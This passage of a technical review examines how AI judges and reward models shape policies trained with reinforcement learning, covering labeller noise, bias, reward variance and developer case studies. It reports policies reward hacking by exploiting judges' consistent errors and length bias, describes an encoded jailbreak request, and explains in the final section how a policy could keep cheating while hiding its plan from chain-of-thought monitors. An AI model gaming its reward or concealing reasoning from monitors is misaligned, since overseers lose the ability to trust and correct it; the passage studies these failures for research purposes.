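A change in the training method may sometimes substitute for a larger judge. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on GSM8K with untrained judges of 1.5, 3 and 4 billion parameters. Training with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge and gradient regularisation, which penalises large gradients, led to the same performance as training with the 4-billion-parameter judge without regularisation. The run with the smaller judge took 84 minutes and the run with the larger one took 88, so the smaller judge saved very little time at this scale.

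## Why better agreement need not give a better policy

In several of the experiments so far, a labeller or judge that agreed more often with its target produced a policy that was no better, or was worse. An agreement rate measures how often the labeller is wrong, but not whether its mistakes follow a pattern, how far apart it scores the answers it ranks correctly, or how well it would judge answers unlike those in the test. Each of these can affect the policy more than the number of mistakes does. Some of the results below are proven, but only for simplified versions of training, and using them to explain the earlier experiments is mostly conjecture.

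### Random mistakes

Suppose a labeller picks the better of two answers 70% of the time, and its mistakes are random. With enough comparisons, the reward-model loss is lowest when the better answer scores $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, above the other, so the reward model still ranks the two answers correctly. A labeller that is right 90% of the time produces a gap of about 2.20. The optimal policy depends on the gap divided by $\beta$, so a developer could get the same policy from the weaker labeller by making $\beta$ 2.6 times smaller.

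This conclusion follows from the loss, but only if the labeller is right more than half the time on every kind of pair, its mistakes are unrelated to what the answers contain, and the reward model has enough data.

Random mistakes do raise the amount of data needed. If a labeller reverses a share $e$ of the choices people would make, a human preference of $p$ becomes

$$p' = e + (1-2e)\,p.$$

With $e = 0.3$, a preference of 60% shrinks to 54%. It stays above 50%, but the number of labels needed to detect it grows by a factor of about $1/(1-2e)^2$, which here is 6.25.

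PaLM 2 XS agreed with people on 62.7% of pairs and PaLM 2 L on 78.0%. By the same reasoning, if all their disagreements were random, one label from L would be worth roughly five from XS. The 92,000 pairs in Lee and colleagues' summarisation data, labelled by XS, would then be worth about 19,000 labelled by L, which is still a usable dataset. This may partly explain why the policies trained on labels from XS and L had such similar win rates over the baseline (68% and 71%), but nobody has tested this.

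Experiments with artificial noise support the general argument. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B after replacing different proportions of the human labels with random ones. Accuracy on RewardBench was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels replaced and 75.7% with half replaced. It fell to 53.2%, close to chance, only when all the labels were replaced.

Position bias is systematic, but it acts like random error if the better answer is equally likely to come first or second. For example, a labeller might be wrong on 50% of pairs when the better answer comes first and on 10% when it comes second. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that this labeller gives the same expected training loss as one that is wrong on 30% of pairs in either order. This strengthens the earlier explanation of how a reward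 model trained on XS's labels could be more accurate than XS.

In direct scoring, random error affects the updates to the policy. Write the labeller's score as $r(x,y) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ averages zero for every answer. REINFORCE multiplies the score by the gradient of the answer's log-probability, and the noise contributes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = 0.$$

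The expected update is therefore the same as without noise, but individual updates vary more. Averaging eight independent judgements of each answer cuts the variance of the noise to an eighth.

The proof requires new noise each time a text is scored. An expected score computed from token probabilities is always the same for the same text, so any error in it is fixed. If similar answers share the error, the policy can learn to produce more of them.

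### Consistent mistakes

More data does not remove a labeller's consistent preference for something people do not value, such as extra length. In their statistical survey, Liu and colleagues treat a simple reward model as a logistic regression on the differences between two answers' features. If a labeller's choices depend on quality plus a bonus for length, and length is one of the features, the regression learns the bonus along with the quality. Extra labels only make the estimate of the bonus more precise. In direct scoring, the labeller's grade already includes the same bonus.

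Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove how such a bonus changes the policy. Their subject is sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false beliefs, but the theorem covers any measurable feature $g$ of an answer, including length. In the notation used here, the average of $g$ changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}.$$

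The feature becomes more common if, among the starting model's answers, those with the feature have a higher value of $e^{r/\beta}$ on average than those without it. The theorem takes the reward as given, so it applies to a labeller's scores as well as to a reward model's. It describes the exact optimum of the penalised objective, which real training only approaches.

A small bonus in reward can change the policy a lot. Suppose the starting model writes short and long answers equally often, and they are equally good, but long answers get 0.1 points more. With $\beta = 0.05$, the optimal policy favours long answers by $e^{2}$ to 1, so their share rises from 50% to 88%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a labeller with this bonus prefers the long answer in only 52.5% of such pairs. If people were evenly split on these pairs, every labeller would agree with them half the time, so an agreement test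 would not reveal the preference.

Two labellers with the same agreement rate can have very different effects. Suppose one is wrong at random on 22% of all pairs. The other is right on only 30% of the pairs in a particular fifth of the data, perhaps those in which the better answer is short, and on 90% of the rest. Both agree with people 78% of the time. With enough data, a reward model trained on the first labeller's choices ranks every pair correctly, while one trained on the second's reverses the order in that fifth.

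*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes this failure formally. It splits the expected loss on each input into parts from correct and wrong labels, weighted by how often each occurs. Ordinary training fits the errors where wrong labels outnumber correct ones. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar argument about human raters whose choices shift together, for example because they share working conditions.

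Some consistent errors are harmless, such as giving every answer one extra point. *Beyond Binary Preferences* found that a systematic shift in the labels, meant to imitate poorly calibrated raters, made almost no difference to its reward models.

A larger labeller should therefore help most where it removes consistent mistakes, and less where it only removes random ones that a large dataset would average out. This is an inference from the theory, and no experiment described so far has separated the two kinds of error while varying the labeller's size. Larger models are also not reliably less biased. GPT-4 had a weaker preference for length than GPT-3.5, but Shapira and colleagues cite evidence that sycophancy tends to increase with model size.

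*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as the opposite, but a small AI labeller can be noisy as well as biased. PaLM 2 XS, for example, gave contradictory preferences on more than half of all pairs when the order of the responses changed. Where AI feedback does have low noise and high bias, more labels would bring little benefit and a better labeller would bring a lot.

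### Accurate rewards that are nearly equal

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the speed of training also depends on how far apart they are. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study reward variance, the variance of the scores over the answers a policy is likely to give to a prompt. If those answers all get nearly the same score, the gradient is close to zero, so training is slow.

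They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

If the variance is eight times smaller, this minimum time doubles. The bound applies to both the true reward and the one used in training, and it holds for language models that generate one token at a time. It assumes exact gradients and very small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from samples.

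Their second theorem shows that training a policy with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training it with an almost entirely inaccurate one can be fast. In the proof, the accurate model ranks every answer correctly but gives almost the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to produce. The inaccurate model ranks nearly all the answers wrongly but gives one excellent answer a far higher score than the rest, so the policy moves towards that answer quickly. The proof covers only tabular policies, which have a separate adjustable number for each possible answer. A third theorem, also limited to tabular policies, shows that which of two reward models is better can depend on the starting policy.

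Razin and colleagues tested these ideas on a policy based on Pythia-2.8B, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of people. They fitted five reward models to pairs that ArmoRM had labelled, varying the share of pairs written by the policy itself. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They put all the rewards on a common scale before comparing them. The table leaves out two of the fitted models.

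| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Fitted to an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Fitted to other models' answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate models did. Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. The last two correlations are negative partly because the researchers built the compressed reward to be accurate and slow. For the first couple of passes, a fitted reward model even worked better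 than ArmoRM itself.

The advantage did not last in longer runs with a fitted reward model, where the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell because of reward hacking. High variance was also not enough without accuracy. Among four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and its own reward rose the most, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise correspondingly.

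Low variance could explain why Lee and colleagues' more accurate summarisation reward model produced the weaker policy, since their training runs were also fairly short. They do not report the variance of either reward, so this is a guess. The same applies to the simulations in which more accurate judges gave weaker policies.

### Eight answers with the same grade

With direct scoring, the labeller may give all eight answers to a prompt a 7. The scores then have no variance and provide no learning signal for GRPO. Expected scores would usually differ slightly, and GRPO then divides the differences by their standard deviation, as in this invented example.

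| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer grade | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Expected score | 7.12 | 7.08 | 7.05 | 7.02 | 6.98 | 6.96 | 6.92 | 6.87 |
| Value after GRPO's scaling | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.7 |

The scores span only a quarter of a point, with a standard deviation of 0.078. If the differences were ten times larger, the last row would be the same, so GRPO gives a nearly tied group as much weight as one with clear differences.

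That is useful if the small differences are real, but they may be noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) writes the variance of the scores as $\text{Var}(f) + \tau^2$, where $f$ is an answer's true quality and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the noise. If $\tau$ were 0.07 in the example, noise would make up about 80% of the variance. If larger true differences made the standard deviation of the scores ten times larger, the same noise would make up less than 1%.

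The paper tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using a fitted reward model, with and without the division. Leaving out the division raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval from 57.0% to 61.2%. On mathematics problems, where an answer checker gave a reward of 0 or 1, the division neither helped nor hurt. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same amplification in image generation, where tiny differences between similar images turn into an "illusory advantage", and replaces the score for each image with pairwise preferences.

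*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, calculates how large the effect can be. With eight outputs and rewards of 0 or 1, the largest scaling factor is at most 1.51 times the smallest among groups that contain both rewards. With rewards averaged over 40 people, one person's vote can count as much as a unanimous choice by all 40. The researchers describe their result as a worst case. One run with averaged rewards diverged, but another trained normally once they controlled output length.

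#### When the prompt is too easy

Near-ties may also arise because the answers are equally good. In *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (Kim, Ho and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters compared two of a policy's answers to each prompt and judged whether they differed in quality. It found no difference on 8.1% of prompts when the policy had 0.6 billion parameters and on 40.5% when it had 4 billion.

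In a separate check, a model graded eight answers to each prompt from 0 to 100. On prompts where the labeller had found no difference, the answers averaged 90.8 points, with a standard deviation of 6.2. On the other prompts, they averaged 78.2, with a standard deviation of 10.0. The high scores suggest that many of the first group of prompts were too easy for the policy. But the same kind of model made both judgements, so the check cannot rule out flaws that an 8-billion-parameter judge misses. A larger labeller would help if the answers had such flaws, but not if they were equally good.

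Kim and colleagues address this by making the prompt harder. One prompt asked for a friendly email to an employee about the company's rule on doctor's notes, and all eight answers scored 100. After the model added a requirement to name the specific policy, the average score on the original criteria fell to 92.5 and the standard deviation rose to 14.9. Across three tests of instruction following, a 1.7-billion-parameter policy averaged 49.1 without training, 50.5 after training on the original prompts, and 52.0 after training on prompts adapted in this way with the same judge.

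### Old pairs and new answers

An agreement rate also depends on which answers are in the test. Suppose a labeller is right on 95% of ordinary comparisons but only 40% of those involving confident nonsense. If 2% of the test pairs involve such nonsense, the agreement rate is 93.9%. If the policy learns to write it, and half of all comparisons come to involve it, the labeller is right only 67.5% of the time, although its accuracy on each kind of comparison has not changed.

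Razin and colleagues' table shows that the choice of test answers can be misleading even before any such drift. Of the five reward models, the one fitted only to other models' answers was the most accurate on those answers and the least accurate on the policy's own. They found that reward models with this combination trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

To see how much of this problem direct scoring can solve, write the reward model's score as

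$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + b(x,y) + m(x,y),$$

where $q$ is the answer's quality, $b$ is the labeller's error and $m$ is the further error from fitting a reward model to the labeller's judgements. Staleness is growth in $m$ during training. Direct scoring removes $m$ but leaves $b$, which may also grow as the answers change. This is a way of sorting the errors and proves nothing about their size.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that $b$ alone can spoil a run. The Google DeepMind team trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the reward was the share of positive votes. This was direct scoring, so there was no reward model that could go stale.

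The reward kept rising, but the policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's verdicts matched the answer key less and less well. Averaging eight votes should have removed much of the random error, so the policy was probably exploiting mostly consistent errors. A still weaker judge led to faster reward hacking, as we would expect from the argument about labeller size.

Adding a critic helped. The policy also learned to argue that its own solutions were wrong, and the judge read these criticisms before voting. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when the answer key supplied the reward, and stayed near its peak for longer than without the critic. But the critic could exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, its criticisms grew much longer and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length.

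### Correcting AI labels with a few human ones

If a labeller's mistakes are consistent, a developer can estimate the bias they cause on a small set of human labels and subtract it. Suppose an AI judge prefers a new policy in 70% of 10,000 comparisons. On another 400 comparisons, the judge prefers it in 69% and people prefer it in 61%. The judge's figure is 8 points too high on the second set, so the corrected estimate for the first is 62%. If the judge and the people disagree on 15% of individual pairs, the standard error of the corrected estimate is about 1.9 points, compared with 2.4 from the 400 human choices alone.

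Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply this idea to training. Their debiased version of DPO starts with the ordinary loss $\ell$ on $N$ AI-labelled pairs and subtracts an estimate of the bias from $n$ pairs that have both an AI label $\hat z$ and a human label $z$:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\hat z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\big[\ell(\hat z_j) - \ell(z_j)\big].$$

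If the two labels on a pair agree, the bracket is zero. The weight $w_j$ matters when one model wrote the answers in the human-labelled set and another wrote the AI-labelled answers. It gives more influence to pairs that the second model would have been more likely to write.

Xia and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far the resulting policy's expected reward falls below the best achievable. The bound is proportional to

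$$\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\left(\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}} + \sqrt{\nu}\,\lVert \hat w - w\rVert\right),$$

where $\nu$ is the rate at which AI and human labels disagree, $v$ measures how flexible the class of policies is, and the last term is the error from estimating the weights. The proof assumes that human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that some policy in the class can express the true reward, and that the class is not too complex. It also assumes that the weights and the starting model's probabilities never fall below $\epsilon$.

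The assumption about $\epsilon$ is demanding for text because any particular long answer has a tiny probability, which makes $\epsilon$ tiny and the bound very large. The result is more useful for understanding how the error shrinks than for estimating its size.

A better labeller reduces the number of human labels needed. For a given error in the second term, that number is proportional to $\nu$. Replacing PaLM 2 XS with L would cut disagreement from 37.3% to 22.0%, and so cut the human labels needed by about 40%. This gain from higher agreement is predictable because human labels correct the consistent part of the error.

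A second method drops the Bradley–Terry assumption and directly estimates how often people would prefer the policy's answers to the starting model's. When there are far more AI labels than human ones, and under further assumptions, no other standard estimator has a lower error as the amount of data grows. The method requires human-labelled answers that cover what the policy might write, so neither method corrects mistakes on answers unlike any that people have labelled.

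The main tests used random errors, which are easier to correct than bias. Xia and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels at random and restored the correct labels on a fifth of the pairs. The policy's summaries beat the reference summaries 65.0% of the time with ordinary DPO on the mixed labels, 78.8% with the correction and 80.4% when all the labels were correct. By the formula for random mistakes, a label with a 40% chance of being reversed carries only about 4% as much information as a correct one. So most of the useful information must have been in the correct fifth, but the main comparisons include no policy trained on that fifth alone.

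A further test on dialogue used real disagreement between two models, with Qwen3-1.7B as the labeller and Qwen3-30B-A3B in place of people. The two models agreed on 62.4% of pairs. The correction raised the win rate from 72.3% to 79.1%, compared with 83.7% when the larger model labelled everything. Because the larger model also judged the finished policies, the test shows that the method can recover one model's preferences from another's labels, but not how well it would recover people's.

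## What developers report about their own training

Most of the experiments so far used small policies and public data. Companies that train models for release work on a larger scale, and some describe their reward designs in technical reports and system cards, which are documents released with a new model. These disclosures can show that a method is workable in a large training run, but rarely that it beat the alternative, because developers choose what to disclose and seldom publish the runs needed for a comparison.

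### A judge that reads the safety policy

OpenAI uses a method it calls deliberative alignment to train reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. The model first learns from examples to reason through OpenAI's safety policies. It then goes through reinforcement learning, where a judge model that has been given the same policies supplies the reward. The method needs no human-labelled answers.

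In one published example, a user asks for advice on untraceable payments for an adult website, to avoid detection by the police. The user encodes the request and surrounds it with instructions meant to make the model comply. The trained model decodes the request in its chain of thought, identifies the trick and works through the relevant policy, then refuses in the style the policy prescribes.

Deliberative alignment is direct RLAIF with a long written standard in the judge's prompt. As in Constitutional AI, people write rules instead of labelling answers, but the judge's scores train the policy directly, without a reward model fitted to AI labels. The method has also been used outside research. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models from 2025, OpenAI credits deliberative alignment with enabling the models to reason about its safety policies when they receive a potentially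 unsafe prompt.

OpenAI does not publish the sizes of these models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the judge is larger than the policy. The release of o3 shows that a directly queried judge can be part of training a commercial model, but not how much the judge contributed, since the first stage alone may account for much of the behaviour. The developers of the open model Apertus did report choosing their judge for its benchmark scores and cost, but those reasons concern the choice between judges and do not cover fitted reward models.

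### A judge about as large as the policy

The company Gnani.AI has published a much fuller account, including several failures. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for English and eight Indian languages, built from an open NVIDIA model. For the released version, the team used reinforcement learning only on tasks that a program can check. In a separate, unreleased branch, they trained a judge to extend reinforcement learning to open-ended requests.

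The policy and the judge are close in size, in both total parameters and parameters used per token. The policy has 31.75 billion parameters and uses 3.31 billion per token. The judge started as a version of Google's Gemma 4 that has 26 billion parameters and uses about 4 billion per token.

To train the judge, the team took prompts written in Indian languages and added translations of English ones. Two models answered each prompt, and Gemini Flash, a Google model, rated which answer was better on a seven-point scale. This produced 98,327 labelled pairs in Hindi, Telugu, Tamil and Malayalam, four of the policy's eight Indian languages. These pairs made up 72.4% of the judge's training examples, which included no human preferences in Indian languages.

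The judge reasons about two answers, gives each a helpfulness score and then has to rank one above the other. The team trained it with GRPO, and the main part of its reward was

$$R = 4\,c \;-\; 1.2\,H_{1.5}(d_r) \;-\; 0.6\,\big[H_1(d_1) + H_1(d_2)\big],$$

where $c$ is 1 if the judge ranked the right answer first and 0 otherwise, $d_r$ is the error in the strength of its ranking, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the errors in the two helpfulness scores. $H$ is the Huber loss, which grows with the square of a small error and in proportion to a large one. A judge that picks the right answer but misses the strength of the ranking by one point and one of the scores by one point gets $4 - 0.6 - 0.3 = 3.1$. A verdict that a program could not read cost 8 points, more than any readable verdict could lose.

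The error terms were necessary because all the sampled verdicts favoured the same answer in 78% of groups, and a reward for the ranking alone would have given GRPO nothing to learn from in those groups. The team also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because it would have magnified tiny differences in calibration in these groups.

The judge scored 90.8 on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, compared with 87.3 for a generative reward model with 235 billion parameters. Most of the lead came from the hard cases, in which style and substance point to different answers (86.4 against 77.4). The smaller judge was slightly behind on ordinary chat. It scored 88.3 on a subset of JudgeBench, but only 83.7 when the team limited its output to 4,096 tokens, because it sometimes reached the limit before giving a verdict. A judge with such a limit during training would be less accurate than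 its headline score suggests.

Raj and colleagues state that they have not validated the judge against human preferences in Indian languages. This is a serious gap because the judge learned to reproduce Gemini Flash's choices on Hindi or Tamil text, including any consistent bias in them, and RM-Bench cannot detect such a bias.

### What the policy gained and lost

During the policy's training, the judge compared 16 answers to each prompt. Comparing every pair would have taken 120 calls, so the team arranged the answers in a ring and had the judge compare each one with its two neighbours, which takes 16 calls. Each answer appears first once and second once, which cancels out position bias. However, an average answer will look strong if both its neighbours are poor.

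The judge supplied only part of the reward. Other terms dealt with repetition, the length of the reasoning and whether the policy wrote in a consistent script. The team used the version of the judge from step 100 of its training, after which the judge began to get worse, and describes no further updates to it while the policy trained.

The table compares the policy after 20 steps against the judge with the same policy before them.

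| Test | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | +13.2 |
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | +8.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | +5.8 |
| Instructions in Indian languages | +4.4 |
| Mathematics | +2.7 |
| Extracting answers from English text (XQuAD) | −38.3 |
| Extracting answers from Indian-language text (XQuAD) | −32.8 |
| Translation (FLORES-IN) | −17 |

The gains are on tests the judge did not grade, but they may not all reflect better knowledge or reasoning. The policy also left fewer answers empty or unfinished on most of these tests, and such changes can affect a score substantially. In an earlier run without a judge, accuracy on one benchmark rose from 51.0% to 85.8%, and Raj and colleagues could reproduce 94% of that gain by changing only how often the model put its final answer in the expected box.

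#### The same answer in a longer sentence

The losses on extraction were mostly a matter of form. These tests ask for a short phrase from a passage and score the overlap between the model's words and the reference. The score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of the model's words that belong to the reference answer and $R$ is the share of the reference answer that the model included. Before training with the judge, the policy returned the bare phrase. Afterwards it put the phrase in a sentence, which added a median of 9 to 17 tokens, depending on the test. If the right answer has two words and the model surrounds them with ten others, $R$ is still 1 but $P$ drops to 1/6, and the score falls from 1 to 0.29.

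The model's answers still contained the correct phrase about as often as before, but training had led it to reply in conversational full sentences even on tasks that call for a terse answer. Someone chatting with the model might prefer the full sentence, but a program that expects a name or a date would fail on it.

#### The wrong language

When the task was to translate into English, the share of the policy's outputs in the English script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%. The policy often copied the Indian-language source instead of translating it.

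The cause of the fall is uncertain. Gemini Flash's labels may have favoured replies in Indian languages, or the judge may have learned that preference from the mix of prompts. The reward for a consistent script may also have contributed, if it discouraged the policy from leaving the script of the prompt. Raj and colleagues do not report runs that separate the judge's effect from those of the other reward terms, so the fall is evidence against this mixture of rewards, not against AI judges in general.

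The model that Gnani.AI did release had the opposite fault, although no judge was used in its reinforcement learning. On a test of extraction from Indian-language text, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. The programs that supplied the reward never checked the language of the answers. In a sibling branch, the team added a reward for the right language along with several other changes, and the score on this kind of task rose well above its initial level. Training with the judge then started from that branch. A developer who replaces programs with a judge therefore still has to make sure that some part of the reward covers the language and form of the answer.

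### Repairing the damage

The team restored most of the lost behaviour without touching the judge. The judge-trained policy wrote answers to about 30,000 prompts, and its earlier version, from before the judge, acted as a teacher. At each token, the team compared the two models' probabilities for the next one and trained the policy to reduce

$$\tfrac12\,D_{\text{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) + \tfrac12\,D_{\text{KL}}(p_S \,\|\, p_T),$$

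where $p_T$ comes from the teacher and $p_S$ from the policy. The first term penalises the policy for neglecting words the teacher would use, and the second for using words the teacher would avoid.

This recovered 81% of the loss across six benchmarks where scores had fallen, and translation returned to its starting level within measurement error. All the prompts were mathematics and multiple-choice questions, so the policy did not relearn translation from translation examples. The policy kept the whole gain on MMLU-Pro and about three quarters of the gains in code and mathematics, but only a third of the gain on GPQA Diamond. Some other abilities declined, including grade-school mathematics in Indian languages, where the score fell by 4.8 points.

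Averaging the weights of the two models took less compute than distillation, but it recovered only 41% of the lost performance on extraction, compared with 84% for distillation. When the team moved the weights further in the direction that training with the judge had taken them, extraction got even worse, which suggests that training longer on the same reward would not have fixed the problem by itself. Later checkpoints from the original run had the same faults.

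### Mixing a judge with automatic checks

Adding rewards from answer keys might seem a simpler cure. The team tried it, with the judge scoring 70% of the prompts and programs scoring mathematics and multiple-choice questions on the other 30%. The attempt failed because GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers with equal rewards. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that 16 attempts are all right or all wrong is

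$$p^{16} + (1-p)^{16}.$$

This is negligible when $p$ is one half but 44% when $p$ is 0.95. The training program discarded such groups and generated others.

Between 35% and 49% of the groups with automatic checks disappeared in this way. None of the judge's groups did, because the judge had to prefer one answer in every comparison. The intended 70:30 mixture became roughly 80:20, and each step took 2.27 times as long as with the judge alone. The team had been monitoring only the judge's prompts, where the problem could not occur. It stopped the run after thirty steps.

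About 40% of the checked problems were ones the policy almost always solved or almost always missed, so better problem selection would have avoided most of the waste. The filter also removed checked groups in which every answer was equally good, but kept the judge's rankings of answers that may have been just as close in quality.

The Gnani.AI study shows that a judge of about the policy's size can, within the same 20 steps, produce large gains on some tasks and ruin performance on others. It does not settle which kind of reward to use, because the team did not train a comparable policy with the 235-billion-parameter judge, with a fitted scalar reward model or on human preferences.

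### What the grader is allowed to see

A developer who uses a judge has to decide whether it should read the policy's chain of thought, as well as whether it should reason before giving its own verdict. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out initial guidelines for large reinforcement learning runs. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. This is meant to keep models from learning to evade chain-of-thought monitoring.

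In such monitoring, an automated system reads the reasoning and flags suspicious behaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that this can work because the reasoning may contain things that training discourages in the output, such as an intention to misbehave. If a policy plans in its chain of thought to cheat on a programming test, and a grader reads the plan and lowers the reward, the policy can recover the reward either by not cheating or by cheating without writing down the plan. In the second case, the reward rises even though the policy still cheats, and the monitor no longer has a written plan to flag.

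The guideline allows a separate monitor to read the chain of thought and alert staff, provided its findings do not feed into the reward. Training under the guideline still puts some pressure on the reasoning, because a reward for the final answer favours whatever reasoning leads to high-scoring answers.

OpenAI presents this as a guideline for future runs, and its past training has not always met it. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, examines OpenAI's disclosure that graders had seen the chain of thought in some of the reinforcement learning of its recent models. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not damaged its ability to monitor the models, and the reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis. It is easy to imagine a similar accident with a directly queried judge, because its prompt may be assembled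 from a full transcript.

Hiding the reasoning from the judge also makes it harder to control. At Gnani.AI, the judge saw only the final answers, and the length of the policy's reasoning began to drift. When Raj and colleagues added a bonus for the shortest reasoning in each group, the average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the scores from the judge kept improving. A bonus for staying near a target length still cut the policy's reasoning by 60% and lowered its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, by more than 25 points. The team settled on a penalty that applied only above a generous limit.
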